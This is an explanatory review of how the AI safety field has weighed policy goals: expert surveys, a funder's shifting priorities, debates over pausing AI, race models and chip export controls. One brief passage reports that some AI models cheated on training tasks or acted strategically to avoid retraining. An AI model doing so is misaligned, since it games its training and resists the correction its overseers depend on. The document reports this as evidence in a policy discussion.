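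That missing column matters a lot to a field worried about sign uncertainty. Two ideas can be equally likely to help while only one of them might do harm, as with Muehlhauser's two imaginary grants. A careful rater could account for this by lowering the risky idea's impact rating, but someone reading the database would then see a middling score and couldn't tell whether the idea was safe and modest or a dangerous gamble.

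The confidence ratings don't all mean the same thing, so sorting the list by them doesn't produce a reliable order. Some came from a partner organisation, GCR Policy, which defined "confidence" as confidence that an idea was good, though it didn't always follow that definition. Olvera used the word to mean confidence that the rating was accurate. If both were sure that an idea was useless, it should have received low confidence from GCR Policy and high confidence from Olvera.

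Access is limited mainly to people who work on existential risk from AI, and users are asked not to cite an idea's inclusion as evidence of support. An idea could enter the database simply because somebody had written it down.

### Making people choose

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with each of the 50. This is good evidence of support for the practices, but respondents could approve of one without giving up another, so the results are little help in deciding which to push for first.

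*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* comes closer to the problem funders face. A blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, to value various goods relative to one additional technical alignment researcher, and kept 50 of the 61 responses. Based on the median answers, one additional researcher was worth the same as giving $125,000 to a good grantmaker, though individual estimates varied widely.

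One of the goods was an improvement of five percentage points in US AI policy, meaning that the likely outcomes would be centred on the 55th percentile of goodness instead of the 50th. Respondents valued it about as much as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, or 13 technical AI academics. One commenter found this absurdly low, since the US government can bind all the leading AI companies. Another replied that influential think tanks were asking for grants of $2 million to $5 million, so $8 million might buy an improvement of that size.

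The larger difficulty is that each respondent used their own definition of a good outcome. Someone who wants a moratorium and someone who wants the US to win an AI race could value better policy equally while wanting opposite laws. The survey can help a funder decide how much to spend on policy compared with research, but it doesn't address what the policy should be.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranked 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. It listed money, expertise and uncertainty about which areas reduce risk most per dollar among the bottlenecks. Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 on whether solving its problems would greatly reduce severe harm, and on whether $10 million over two years would bring clear progress. The two average ratings were multiplied to score how promising the area was.

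The method is clear and deliberately practical, but the sample is very small. Only 53 of the 515 researchers invited took part, and each area got about five assessments on average. The top area, which studies how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25 out of 25 from three importance ratings and four tractability ratings. Most of those invited had written papers in the listed areas, and respondents rated the areas they knew best, so many were probably judging the value of their own work.

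O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance. Their scale would need to change before anyone used it for governance goals, because the lowest importance score means only that a respondent strongly disagrees that success would greatly reduce harm. A respondent who thought success would make the world more dangerous would have to give the same score as one who thought it would change nothing.

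### Seventeen interviews

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024 by the research organisation FAR AI, reports 17 interviews held with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked what the first human-level AI would look like and how it might cause a catastrophe. Respondents then imagined that the AI safety community had prevented such a catastrophe, and explained how. They also named the research or other activity they thought would reduce the risk most, and any big mistakes they thought the movement had made.

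| Way to prevent a catastrophe | In favour | Explicitly unenthusiastic or opposed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Technical solutions | 8 | None reported |
| Regulation | 7 | 2 |
| Spreading a safety mindset among AI developers | 6 | None reported |
| Building a fundamental science of AI | 4 | None reported |
| Slowing AI development | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are lower bounds because the interviewer didn't raise every topic with every person. Seven people favoured regulation, but the other ten weren't necessarily against it or indifferent. Wording also mattered: three people wanted to slow AI development in some way and only one was explicitly against it, but when discussing the movement's mistakes, three thought that advocating a pause was bad and only one favoured a pause.

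Understanding the insides of neural networks was the most popular research direction, with six supporters and two critics. Four people named tests of a model's outward behaviour. Four wanted more work that would help govern AI, though they had different projects in mind. David Krueger wanted to show policymakers how serious the risks were, while Ben Cottier wanted to know how an international watchdog could detect the training of a large model. Cottier also conceded that regulation could backfire if it slowed careful countries and let a reckless one build advanced AI first.

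The interviews also revealed a disagreement about strategy research. Richard Ngo thought it almost axiomatic that understanding things helps, often in unpredictable ways, and preferred not to invent detailed stories about how particular research would prevent a catastrophe. He praised the careful research of Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, but thought some Open Philanthropy reports were too high-level to be robust. Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had listed some of its studies among the most informative work available, though the two men may have had different reports in mind.

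A few respondents objected to the interviewer's whole project because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of how their work would help. People with this view are probably less likely to fill in a questionnaire about theories of victory, so surveys like the 2022 one may underrepresent them.

Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available for an interview, although several respondents criticised it. The interviewer didn't ask directly about bottlenecks, so the closest evidence is the answers about mistakes. Nine people thought the movement relied too much on abstract argument, eight thought it was too insular, and four thought its members deferred too much to a few leaders. If those four are right, some of the field's agreement comes from people copying one another.

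### The 2026 summit

In February 2026, attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, answered questions about risk, timelines and priorities. The organisers published the answers of 59 people who gave permission. The median estimate of the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

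Attendees said whether the community should put more or less effort into various risks. The clearest result was that 43 of the 59 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, attendees leaned very slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). However, those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less.

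A critic pointed out that the question was ambiguous about whether total effort was fixed or could grow. If it was fixed, anyone who wanted more work on one risk had to want less on another, even if they considered both very serious. A slightly negative score therefore doesn't show that attendees had stopped worrying about misaligned AI.

They also chose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. The most common choices were advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the US. Technical safety research came tenth of 14, chosen by 15%. Respondents clearly preferred work that deals with institutions, but the results don't show what advocates should ask for.

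The organisers also reported broad agreement that talent, rather than funding, was the binding constraint. This finding came from attendees' memos, which an AI model helped to summarise, rather than from a survey question. It also compares talent only with funding, so it can't show whether talent was scarcer than strategic clarity.

The critic mainly complained that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one set of ideas, given them memos by some of its central figures, and then presented their answers as what the field's leaders thought. Some memo writers urged more attention to the risk that ranked highest. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. This makes it less likely that the memos directly influenced the answers, but it doesn't remove the effect of the guest list.

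### Has agreement grown?

These surveys can't be used to settle that question, because their participants and questions differed. In 2022 respondents judged funding for 53 governance goals, interviewees in 2023 and 2024 gave open answers about AI safety in general, and attendees in 2026 chose among broad kinds of work. Interest in governance and advocacy probably did rise, since three of the earlier interviewees had complained that the movement underrated public outreach and policy. But people who agree on spending more on policy can still disagree about nearly every specific law.

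People may not know how much they agree. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) introduced a set of monthly polls in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* and noted that the people they had talked to had very different impressions of where the alignment community stood.

Surveys of wider groups also find more agreement that there is a problem than on what to do about it. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (Brandt and Segal) reports foreign policy experts' predictions for 2035, from a 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. But the experts were split on whether the ability to build the most advanced systems would stay with a few actors (46%) or spread to dozens (54%). Monitoring the largest data centres, for example, looks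 like a much better goal if only a few actors can build these systems than if dozens can.

In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, released *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of 111 national security professionals. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, respondents said senior officials lacked technical expertise, which left the government dependent on what companies told it. This matters for any strategy that relies on officials making good decisions at critical moments, because even a clear plan needs people who can judge whether it is working.

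*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks risks rather than interventions, based on a late 2025 survey of 272 experts about 24 risks. Under current practices, the experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, only five risks stayed above 10%. The experts therefore expected mitigation to help, but they judged the measures as a package, so a funder can't tell which ones they expected to help most.

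Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then change their answers over several rounds. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a two-round version to identify tensions in the development of AI governance in Europe. The method would work well for studying intermediate goals, since it can separate real disagreement from confusion over terms. Experts could still converge on a mistake, so their reasons for changing their minds would be more useful to a funder than the final average.

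To measure whether agreement has grown, someone would have to repeat the 2022 questions, preferably with many of the same people. Aird once suggested that Rethink Priorities might run a follow-up survey after a year or two. It would help funders most if it asked separately whether each goal is achievable, whether achieving it would do good or harm, and what evidence would change the respondent's mind.

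## 2023 to 2025: goals a funder came to support and two that stayed disputed

In 2021, Muehlhauser wrote that it was hard to know which policy goals would make a good outcome from transformative AI more likely. In April 2023, about half a year after the Rethink Priorities survey, he quoted that remark in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, added that much had changed since, and listed 12 goals that he tentatively expected to reduce existential risk.

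| What the goals act on | Goals |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Require security features on the most advanced chips. Track those chips and license large clusters of them. Create ways to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly. |
| "Frontier" models, the most capable ones | Control their export. Require a licence to develop them. Require strict information security. Require safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor. |
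| Research | Fund specific kinds of work on alignment, on testing models and on understanding their inner workings. Fund defensive information security. |
| Companies' incentives | Let developers cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. Require reports of certain AI incidents. Clarify when developers are liable for harm. |

He hedged the list heavily. He said that the opinions were his own, not Open Philanthropy's, that none of the goals had received enough scrutiny, and that as far as he knew none was detailed enough to put into practice. He added that any of them could turn out to do more harm than good, even if his general picture of the situation was right. He gave little of his reasoning and wrote that the post shouldn't convince anyone. He also sat on the board of Anthropic, a company that such rules would bind, though he received no pay or shares for it.

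Muehlhauser took his general picture from essays by his colleague Holden Karnofsky, in which transformative AI could bring enormous benefits but an existential catastrophe was plausible enough to be an urgent concern. He thought that the US regulates too much in general, but he made an exception for AI because half of the experts who answered one survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Someone who rejected this picture could reasonably reject most of the list, since a licence for frontier models is mainly a burden if catastrophe is very unlikely.

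In 2017 Flynn had listed several policy questions that he thought nobody could answer yet, and Muehlhauser now leaned one way on some of them. He leaned against governments spending more on AI research, except for safety and security research. Flynn had also asked about strict liability for accidents, and Muehlhauser wanted clearer liability but didn't say how strict it should be. He still had no answer on intellectual property. He mentioned a possible law that would stop companies from relying on "fair use" to train models on copyrighted text, but he hadn't made it a priority to look into such measures.

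### Why he came to favour two of them

The licence for frontier models is the more surprising of the two, because in 2020 Muehlhauser didn't know whether tighter regulation would reduce risk or push AI development towards countries with lower standards. His post makes points that together could answer this question, though he didn't connect them.

First, the licence is narrow. As an example, he suggested requiring it only for models trained with at least as much computing power as $1 billion could buy at the time, which would exempt nearly all developers. Second, it would make other goals achievable, since a government can hardly enforce security rules on projects it doesn't know about. Third, the US restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022 and then persuaded other influential countries to join in. He guessed that global rules for AI could grow in the same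 way, which would make a strict American rule less likely to drive development abroad. But one precedent is weak evidence, and he cited no study of where developers would go.

People who disagree about whether AI should slow down today can still agree to install an emergency shutdown mechanism, because it does nothing until somebody uses it. Muehlhauser's example was a power switch for large clusters that isn't connected to any network. As far as he knew, most data centres lacked one, and the lack had made a fire at a Strasbourg data centre worse. In a footnote he wrote that being able to slow AI during the most dangerous period, which he expected to come later, mattered more than slowing it now. Most of the goals on his list help make that later slowdown possible.

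With this reasoning, he avoided saying whether faster or slower AI was better overall, the question that had troubled him in 2020. He favoured measures that would let someone decide later with better information, and the field had trained future officials for the same reason. It is still somewhat uncertain whether such measures would do more good than harm, because a government that can switch off every large cluster can also use that power against its opponents.

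A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and more public money for AI research. "Recent analyses" had since led him to weakly oppose such measures, partly because they probably bring transformative AI closer, though he added that more analysis could lead him to favour them again. This is the post's clearest case of research turning support for a goal into opposition, but he didn't name the analyses, so readers couldn't check them.

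The economist Tyler Cowen replied that security features on chips sounded like "a complete surveillance society, at least as far as computers are concerned", and would drive much activity underground. Cowen also asked, in a response that a reader copied into the comments on Muehlhauser's post, why someone so worried about AI would leave government subsidies for it untouched. The footnote about subsidies is a partial answer, although ending them wasn't among the 12 goals. Another reader asked whether Open Philanthropy planned to share any of its reasoning, and no one in the thread answered. The field now had a funder's list of goals, but other people couldn't tell which arguments had persuaded Muehlhauser.

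### The funder's approach by 2025

Two of the funder's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, gave a fuller account in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* in 2025, shortly before the funder changed its name to Coefficient Giving. They quoted Muehlhauser's doubts from 2020 and explained that in those years the organisation had mostly paid for academic research, new institutions and training. It had given grantees a lot of freedom and deliberately funded people who disagreed with one another. Berger and Oehlsen then described four changes.

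- AI had improved very quickly. In 2016 the organisation had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, which felt bold at the time. By 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that human-level AI would arrive in June 2033.
- More experts agreed about the worst risks. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all called for the world to treat catastrophic risk from AI as a priority like nuclear war, and prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had turned to safety.
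- There was evidence from real systems. Some models had cheated on their training tasks or acted strategically to avoid retraining, and models had become much better at virology.
- Governments, especially those of the US and China, had begun to compete over AI and the chips it needs.

They sorted the funder's work into three categories. "Visibility" means finding out what the most advanced systems can do and what risks they pose, for instance by testing whether a model can help design a biological weapon. "Safeguards" are technical and policy measures against the worst outcomes, such as methods for training honest models and laws that require large developers to adopt safety practices. "Capacity" means the people and organisations needed for the other two.

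Visibility appeals to a funder who is unsure whether other goals would do good or harm, because accurate information about a model helps people with very different strategies. But the categories don't specify what to do with the information. A test that reveals a dangerous ability might lead one government to restrict the model and another to build its own.

Berger and Oehlsen wrote that experts still disagreed about how different policies would affect the risks, and that the organisation would try several theories and adapt. As an example, they cited two papers from groups it had funded. In one, researchers found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. In the other, RAND, an American research institute, found that the models of the time didn't substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. The studies tested somewhat different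 conditions, so both could be right.

### Research or events

Three of the four changes were mostly events: companies built better systems, their leaders and some famous scientists spoke up, and governments began to compete. The fourth, evidence about misbehaving models, came from technical experiments rather than the strategy research that Flynn and Muehlhauser had asked for.

Events like these can make a goal more urgent without showing whether it is good. If a policy is equally likely to do good or the same amount of harm, its expected value is zero, and doubling the stakes doesn't change that. So faster progress explains why the funder wanted to act, but not why it chose licences and safety tests.

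Other changes can affect whether a goal does more good than harm. When governments are already making AI policy, the alternative to a careful proposal is often a careless one, so a proposal can become worth supporting even if nobody has learned anything new about its effects. A precedent such as the chip controls can also show that something is possible. People can also redesign a goal to remove its most dangerous feature, as Muehlhauser's narrow licence did for the broad "tighter regulation" of 2020. Research probably contributed most to this kind of redesign. None of Muehlhauser's 12 ideas was original to him, and experts had begun drafting details for most of them. The goals that act on chips also depend on knowing who controls the supply chain, which CSET had studied.

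Demand also affected when the list appeared. Muehlhauser said he was publishing it because many people had asked him for policy ideas after the recent advances in AI. He may have held some of these opinions for a while, so the difference between his 2021 and 2023 posts could exaggerate how quickly his views changed. Events seem to explain most of the change in how much the funder was willing to do, and research seems to explain part of the change in what it chose.

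The funder's later growth fits this. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Oehlsen reported that it had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Her main reasons were that transformative AI might arrive within a few years and that other donors might soon bring a lot of new money, which organisations needed time to prepare for, and she didn't mention a breakthrough in strategy.

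Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance still invited research to improve "the field's strategic clarity". The call closed in January 2026 because the funder wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling critical gaps.

### Slowing AI development

None of the 12 goals was simply to slow AI down. Some would slow it as a side effect, but Muehlhauser had given little attention to measures whose only benefit was delay. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, had criticized the whole field for the same neglect in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She wrote that, in her experience, people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed actively slowing it, while putting enormous effort into technical plans that were at least as ambitious.

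The case for slowing AI development starts with the time that safety work takes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the example of a race that doubles the speed of development, leaving researchers half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety, so the loss of safety work may be more than half. Grace added that delay has benefits outside the laboratory, because relations between countries change, public opinion can shift quickly, and a year of delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, only a tiny part of which has to be useful.

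One argument against slowing down is that if only careful developers do it, reckless ones catch up, and the world loses some of its safety margin. Another is that chips keep improving and piling up during a slowdown. When it ends, developers can use all of them at once, and AI may leap ahead instead of advancing in steps that people can study. This stock of unused computing power is an overhang in Dafoe's sense.

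Many people assume that the danger of losing to a rival settles the matter in favour of racing. Grace tested this with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything, which is worth 10 units to each. If they survive and only one has built, that player takes the other's 10 units. These are the average results for one player:

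| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---:|---:|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. A player loses less by building if the other builds, but if the other holds back, the prize isn't worth a 50% chance of destruction.

The result depends on the chance of destruction, $p$. Building against a player who holds back is worth $-1 - 10p + 10(1-p) = 9 - 20p$, which is positive only if $p$ is below 45%. Building against a player who also builds is worth $-1 - 10p$, while holding back is worth −10, so building is better if $p$ is below 90%. The game is an ordinary arms race below 45%, and nobody has a reason to build above 90%. In between, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. Grace made up the payoffs. If extinction counted for much more than 10 units, the 45% threshold would be much lower,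 but the 90% threshold would not change, because a player whose opponent builds faces the same risk of extinction either way.

Carlsmith makes a similar point with different numbers in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He supposes that the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If your rival is going to rush, you have reason to rush too. If it isn't, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which may well not be worth a better position in the worlds where humanity survives. A government that assumes its rival will race can therefore cause the race it fears. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, also notes that such models have a weakness, because a player who doesn't believe in the danger will rush whatever the other does.

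Grace also built a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one of her settings, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts no effort into safety, and half the benefit of your safety work reaches the rival. In the model, you do best to put everything into safety and let the rival win, even though these conditions seem to favor racing, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than your chance of coming first. She thought her models weren't very good and concluded only that it isn't obvious whether to go faster or slower, and that the answer changes under different plausible assumptions. She tentatively guessed that slowing AI would be good.

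### What the 2023 debate was about

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about pausing AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, sorts their opinions into five groups.

Earlier that year, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, but nobody in the debate defended that proposal. Some participants wanted a short pause just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have the best models to experiment on. Others wanted a pause until a regulator could inspect new models, and a third group wanted a complete stop. The remaining participants wanted no pause.

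*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) made the most detailed case against a pause. Belrose expected a pause to move careless researchers to countries that hadn't joined, and to encourage those countries to invest more. Safety research would also need slow government approval. She thought enforcement would get harder as chips became cheaper, and countries inside the agreement might be tempted to attack those outside it. Pressure to end the pause abruptly would grow as outsiders caught up, which would make a sudden jump in AI capabilities more likely.

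Most of these harms come from a pause that some countries don't join, so a global one would avoid them. But Belrose opposed that too, because she thought the institutions needed to enforce it would make a permanent global tyranny too likely. This objection doesn't depend on how hard alignment is. Alexander thought it silly to worry about world dictatorship, since global treaties usually fail by being too weak. He worried instead about what would happen under a lasting ban. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but thought a world without advanced AI had a more than 50% chance of ending in disaster or deep decline within a century. So he favoured short, carefully designed pauses.

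David Manheim, who supported a regulatory pause, concluded that the vast majority of the differences were about predictions rather than values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and he thought most of those who expected it to go badly were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. If he was right, evidence could eventually bring the two sides together. He was also surprised by how misleading the terms were. He thought many opponents were rejecting something other than what supporters were proposing, which would mean that some of the dispute over whether a pause would help or do harm came from different understandings of the word.

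*AI pause debate 2023* lists a contribution by Aaron Scher titled "It's not obvious that getting dangerous AI later is better". Scher also co-wrote the 2025 report that recommended building the means to halt AI. The two positions are compatible, because someone can want the option of a halt without being sure that delay is good.

### When to slow down

Two models from late 2026 show how much the effect of a pause depends on what happens to computing power during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is about a single laboratory, and *Agreements Have a Clock* is about rivals bound by an agreement.

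*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a calculation for a laboratory that learns nothing useful during a pause. If computing power does not grow in that time, the pause can only add risk, because the laboratory spends longer exposed to the danger posed by its current capabilities. If computing power keeps growing, the laboratory gets through the later stages faster once it resumes, so it spends less time exposed to the dangers there. With the paper's numbers, the added risk and the avoided risk cancel out for a pause that begins in month 12.8, and a pause that begins later raises the total risk.

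Here the rapid catch-up that critics of a pause fear makes an early pause safer. But this result assumes that doubling the speed of development at most doubles the danger per month. If the danger rises more steeply than that, for example because people can't react in time, catching up quickly could add risk, as in the overhang argument. The paper leaves the dispute unsettled, but it shows that the two sides should be arguing about how steeply the danger per month rises with the speed of development.

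In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader when the pause begins. After two years of full compliance, growth in computing power has cut this to under six months, so cheating becomes more tempting over time. In the model's baseline, the latest review the agreement can support is at about month 19 of a proposed 36-month pause, or about month 25 with matched safety research. Both models suggest that a pause that also limited the growth of computing power would be easier to predict and keep, but would place greater demands on the countries that signed it.

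The dispute about timing continued in 2026. People who prefer to wait argue that more advanced models will help with safety research, and that an early pause could use up public patience before the danger is real. Grace's *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) replies that nobody can stop AI at exactly the right moment, and that pausing once makes it easier to pause again. Dickens's *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026) agrees that waiting would make a pause harder to achieve.

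One reader of Grace's post was about evenly split on whether an early pause would make a later one more or less likely. An early pause that did little to reduce the immediate danger and let China catch up could discredit the idea. Others disagreed about whether the covid lockdowns had left people more or less willing to accept them again. Another reader pointed out that Grace hadn't specified who would pause. A country or company acting alone can pause only as long as its lead lasts, whereas a global agreement has no such limit.

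Readers in the same discussion also disagreed about a narrower measure, a pause in releasing models to the public while companies continue to develop them. One reader called this worse than useless in many ways. Another thought it roughly neutral, because it slightly reduces the incentive to build new models but greatly reduces outside scrutiny of the ones companies use internally.

Some people have moved away from the word "pause". *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* (2026) recommends slowing progress instead of stopping it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Zvi discusses an open letter on "pacing" AI and quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. Zvi thinks most of the letter's signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents do, and object only to an extreme acceleration. If he is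 right, the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest.

Being able to slow AI down has more support than slowing it down now. Muehlhauser wanted this ability in 2023, Barnett and Scher recommended it in 2025, and Carlsmith calls developing it "building the brakes". Carlsmith also thinks restraint could do more harm than good if it concentrated power, gave ground to authoritarian governments, provoked a backlash or created an overhang. Developing the ability doesn't avoid all of these problems, since it already gives somebody new powers over AI companies. But it lets a government postpone the hardest judgement, whether to slow down, until it knows more about how dangerous the systems are.

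### Chip export controls

In 2023 Muehlhauser left export controls on chips off his list of 12 goals because he saw both advantages and disadvantages, though he thought they might be a necessary complement to some of the goals. For instance, restricting sales of chip-making machines helps keep the world's advanced chips in one supply chain, where governments could later require security features.

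More than two years later, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (2025), Marsh was still unsure whether export controls did more good than harm. Marsh wrote the post as a guest of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Most of the group's employees tentatively agreed with the post as a whole, but their opinions on export controls varied. Marsh was fully comfortable with only a few specific policies, including a congressional committee on human-level AI and a register of where AI chips are and who owns them, together with a plan to convert data centres so that they could run approved models but not train new ones. The register is close to Muehlhauser's goal of tracking chips, so at least one goal had drawn some agreement since 2023.

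Of the four broad plans the group used to think about strategy, Marsh favoured an agreement between the US and China to slow down and check on each other. Export controls could make such an agreement more or less likely.

If China has fewer advanced chips, the American lead grows. The US can then slow down to work on safety without falling behind, and China, which expects to lose the race, has more reason to seek a deal. But a bigger lead also makes racing look safer to the US. If American leaders think they will probably win, they may refuse terms they would have accepted from a weaker position. So controls help if the US wants a deal and China is holding out, and may do harm if both already want one.

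The second possibility is uncertain, because a larger American lead might only change the terms of an agreement. China could accept stricter limits than the US, and both would still prefer the deal to a race. Controls would then prevent an agreement only if the terms couldn't be adjusted, perhaps because neither government could accept unequal limits, or if controls made racing so much safer overall that no deal would be preferable.

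An illustration with invented numbers shows how sensitive the decision is. Suppose that export controls do 2 units of good if China is the side holding out and 3 units of harm if it isn't. If $p$ is the probability that China is holding out, the controls are worth

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

This is zero when $p$ is 0.6. An analyst who puts the probability at 65% expects the controls to do 0.25 units of good, while one who puts it at 55% expects them to do 0.25 units of harm. They support opposite policies although they hardly disagree about China. Both expect the choice to make little difference, and both would gain far more by finding out what the Chinese government wants. If $p$ is 0.6 and the US could learn the truth before deciding, it would use controls only when they help, for an average gain of 1.2 units.

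Two people who agree completely about bargaining could still disagree about controls on chips because they expect transformative AI at different times. If it is close, the controls deny China computing power when it matters most. If it is further away, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls encourage it to do so, which makes them less effective later. The controls also encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips would make any later agreement harder to verify.

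Marsh was somewhat more hopeful about controls on the machines that make chips, because these slow the growth of China's own industry. But the controls might also speed up China's efforts to build such machines, and that effect could be larger in the long run.

Berger and Oehlsen, giving the funder's later position, thought it very important that democracies stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI, but Muehlhauser had turned against subsidies meant to strengthen the US. These views are compatible if the US keeps its lead by slowing China rather than speeding itself up. The strategy would then depend more on measures like export controls, which Marsh thought might do more harm than good.

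Similar doubts affected one of the goals Muehlhauser had listed, strict information security for frontier models, which was meant to stop dangerous models from spreading. Marsh agreed that data centres able to resist foreign spies would greatly reduce theft, but placed them among the low-confidence policies. Poor security works a little like transparency, so better security could make it easier for a company or government to develop far more powerful AI in secret. It could also intensify a race, since a developer has less reason to push ahead if it expects rivals to steal its models.

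Marsh preferred a version of export controls that avoids part of the dispute. The US would allow exports of chips with built-in mechanisms for checking their location or use. China would have less reason to smuggle chips or replace them with its own, and both countries could use the mechanisms to verify a later agreement. The US would give up some of its lead, so the idea will appeal less to anyone who thinks a deal can't be reached.

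## 2022 to 2026: choosing goals by working back from success

Marsh judged these policies by checking whether each one would help in several possible futures. Other groups had used a similar method since 2022. They describe a future they would accept, look for routes that could lead to it, and prefer goals that help on many of those routes. If a goal helps on nearly all of them, a funder can support it without first predicting which route the world will take.

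A goal can make things go better on a given route, or it can make the world more likely to take a good one. Let $p_r$ be the chance that the world takes route $r$, and $s_r$ the chance that things turn out well if it does. The overall chance of success is $S = \sum_r p_r s_r$, and achieving a goal changes it by about

$$\Delta S \approx \sum_r p_r\,\Delta s_r + \sum_r s_r\,\Delta p_r$$

A funder who counts the routes on which a goal is useful considers only the first sum, but some goals get most of their value from the second.

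### Six stories of success

Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues published *What success looks like* in 2022, the same year Räuker helped run the Rethink Priorities survey. They had found many stories about how AI could go wrong but few about how it could go right. They quoted Karnofsky's view that a convincing picture of a realistic best case would easily be worth billions of dollars if AI companies and governments came to endorse it.

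They sketched six such stories and listed the factors that would make each more likely.

| Story | What goes right | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Easy alignment | AI systems pick up human values without much trouble | Fast technical progress |
| Many safeguards | Tests, monitoring and off switches together catch every dangerous system | Benchmarks, fire alarms, auditing firms, red teams, contingency plans, safety norms, bounties, security clearances, whistleblower protection, transparency rules |
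| Accident and regulation | A trading AI crashes the stock market, and governments impose strict vetting | Lobbying, publicity, field-building, auditing firms, red teams, benchmarks |
| Luck | The first transformative AI happens to do what its operators intend, and they use it to align later ones | Treaties, domestic laws, steering research towards safer designs |
| US-China cooperation | The great powers restrict AI until joint research makes it safe | Treaties, control of computing power, diplomacy |
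| Apollo Project | One state gets far enough ahead to afford safety work, and others stop in return for access | Diplomacy, security clearances, red teams, domestic laws |

Red teams, which look for a system's dangerous failures before it can do harm, appear in three of the six stories. Benchmarks, auditing firms, treaties, domestic laws, diplomacy and security clearances each appear in two, and every other factor appears in only one.

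This count is a poor guide to priorities. The stories aren't equally likely, and Hobbhahn and colleagues considered easy alignment and luck unlikely. The count also gives a factor the same weight whether a story depends on it or it only helps a little. The story of US-China cooperation can hardly happen without a treaty, whereas the Apollo Project might well succeed without red teams. Control of computing power appears only once, although the treaties in the luck story would probably need it too.

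Readers found gaps in the stories. One pointed out that the easy-alignment story didn't consider who would control the aligned systems, or whether those people would know what to do with them. Hobbhahn and colleagues accepted this and said they had left such problems out to keep the post short. Another reader doubted the accident story, arguing that other states might just blame the country responsible, and that new rules would probably cover the use of AI in one industry, not the development of larger models. If that reader is right, one fewer story supports the case for red teams, benchmarks and auditing firms.

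A third reader asked how stable these successes would be. The reply was that the most realistic outcome would be a mix of approaches that never felt fully stable, something like the present situation with nuclear weapons "but on steroids".

### What an end state has to achieve

That outcome would not count as success by the standard that Convergence Analysis proposed in 2024. The organisation had already argued for planning around several scenarios instead of one, because experts' forecasts differ so widely. A scenario here is a combination of assumptions about, for example, when transformative AI arrives, how fast it improves after that and how hard it is to make safe. Three possible answers to each of these questions give 27 scenarios, and a plan made for the most likely one may fail in most of the others.

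In its 2024 post, Convergence Analysis divides each theory of victory into an end state and a strategy for reaching it. It compares these theories to a chess opening that lets a beginner aim for one arrangement of pieces instead of learning to avoid every trap. The comparison is a little too encouraging, because chess players can learn an opening from thousands of earlier games, and AI governance has no comparable record.

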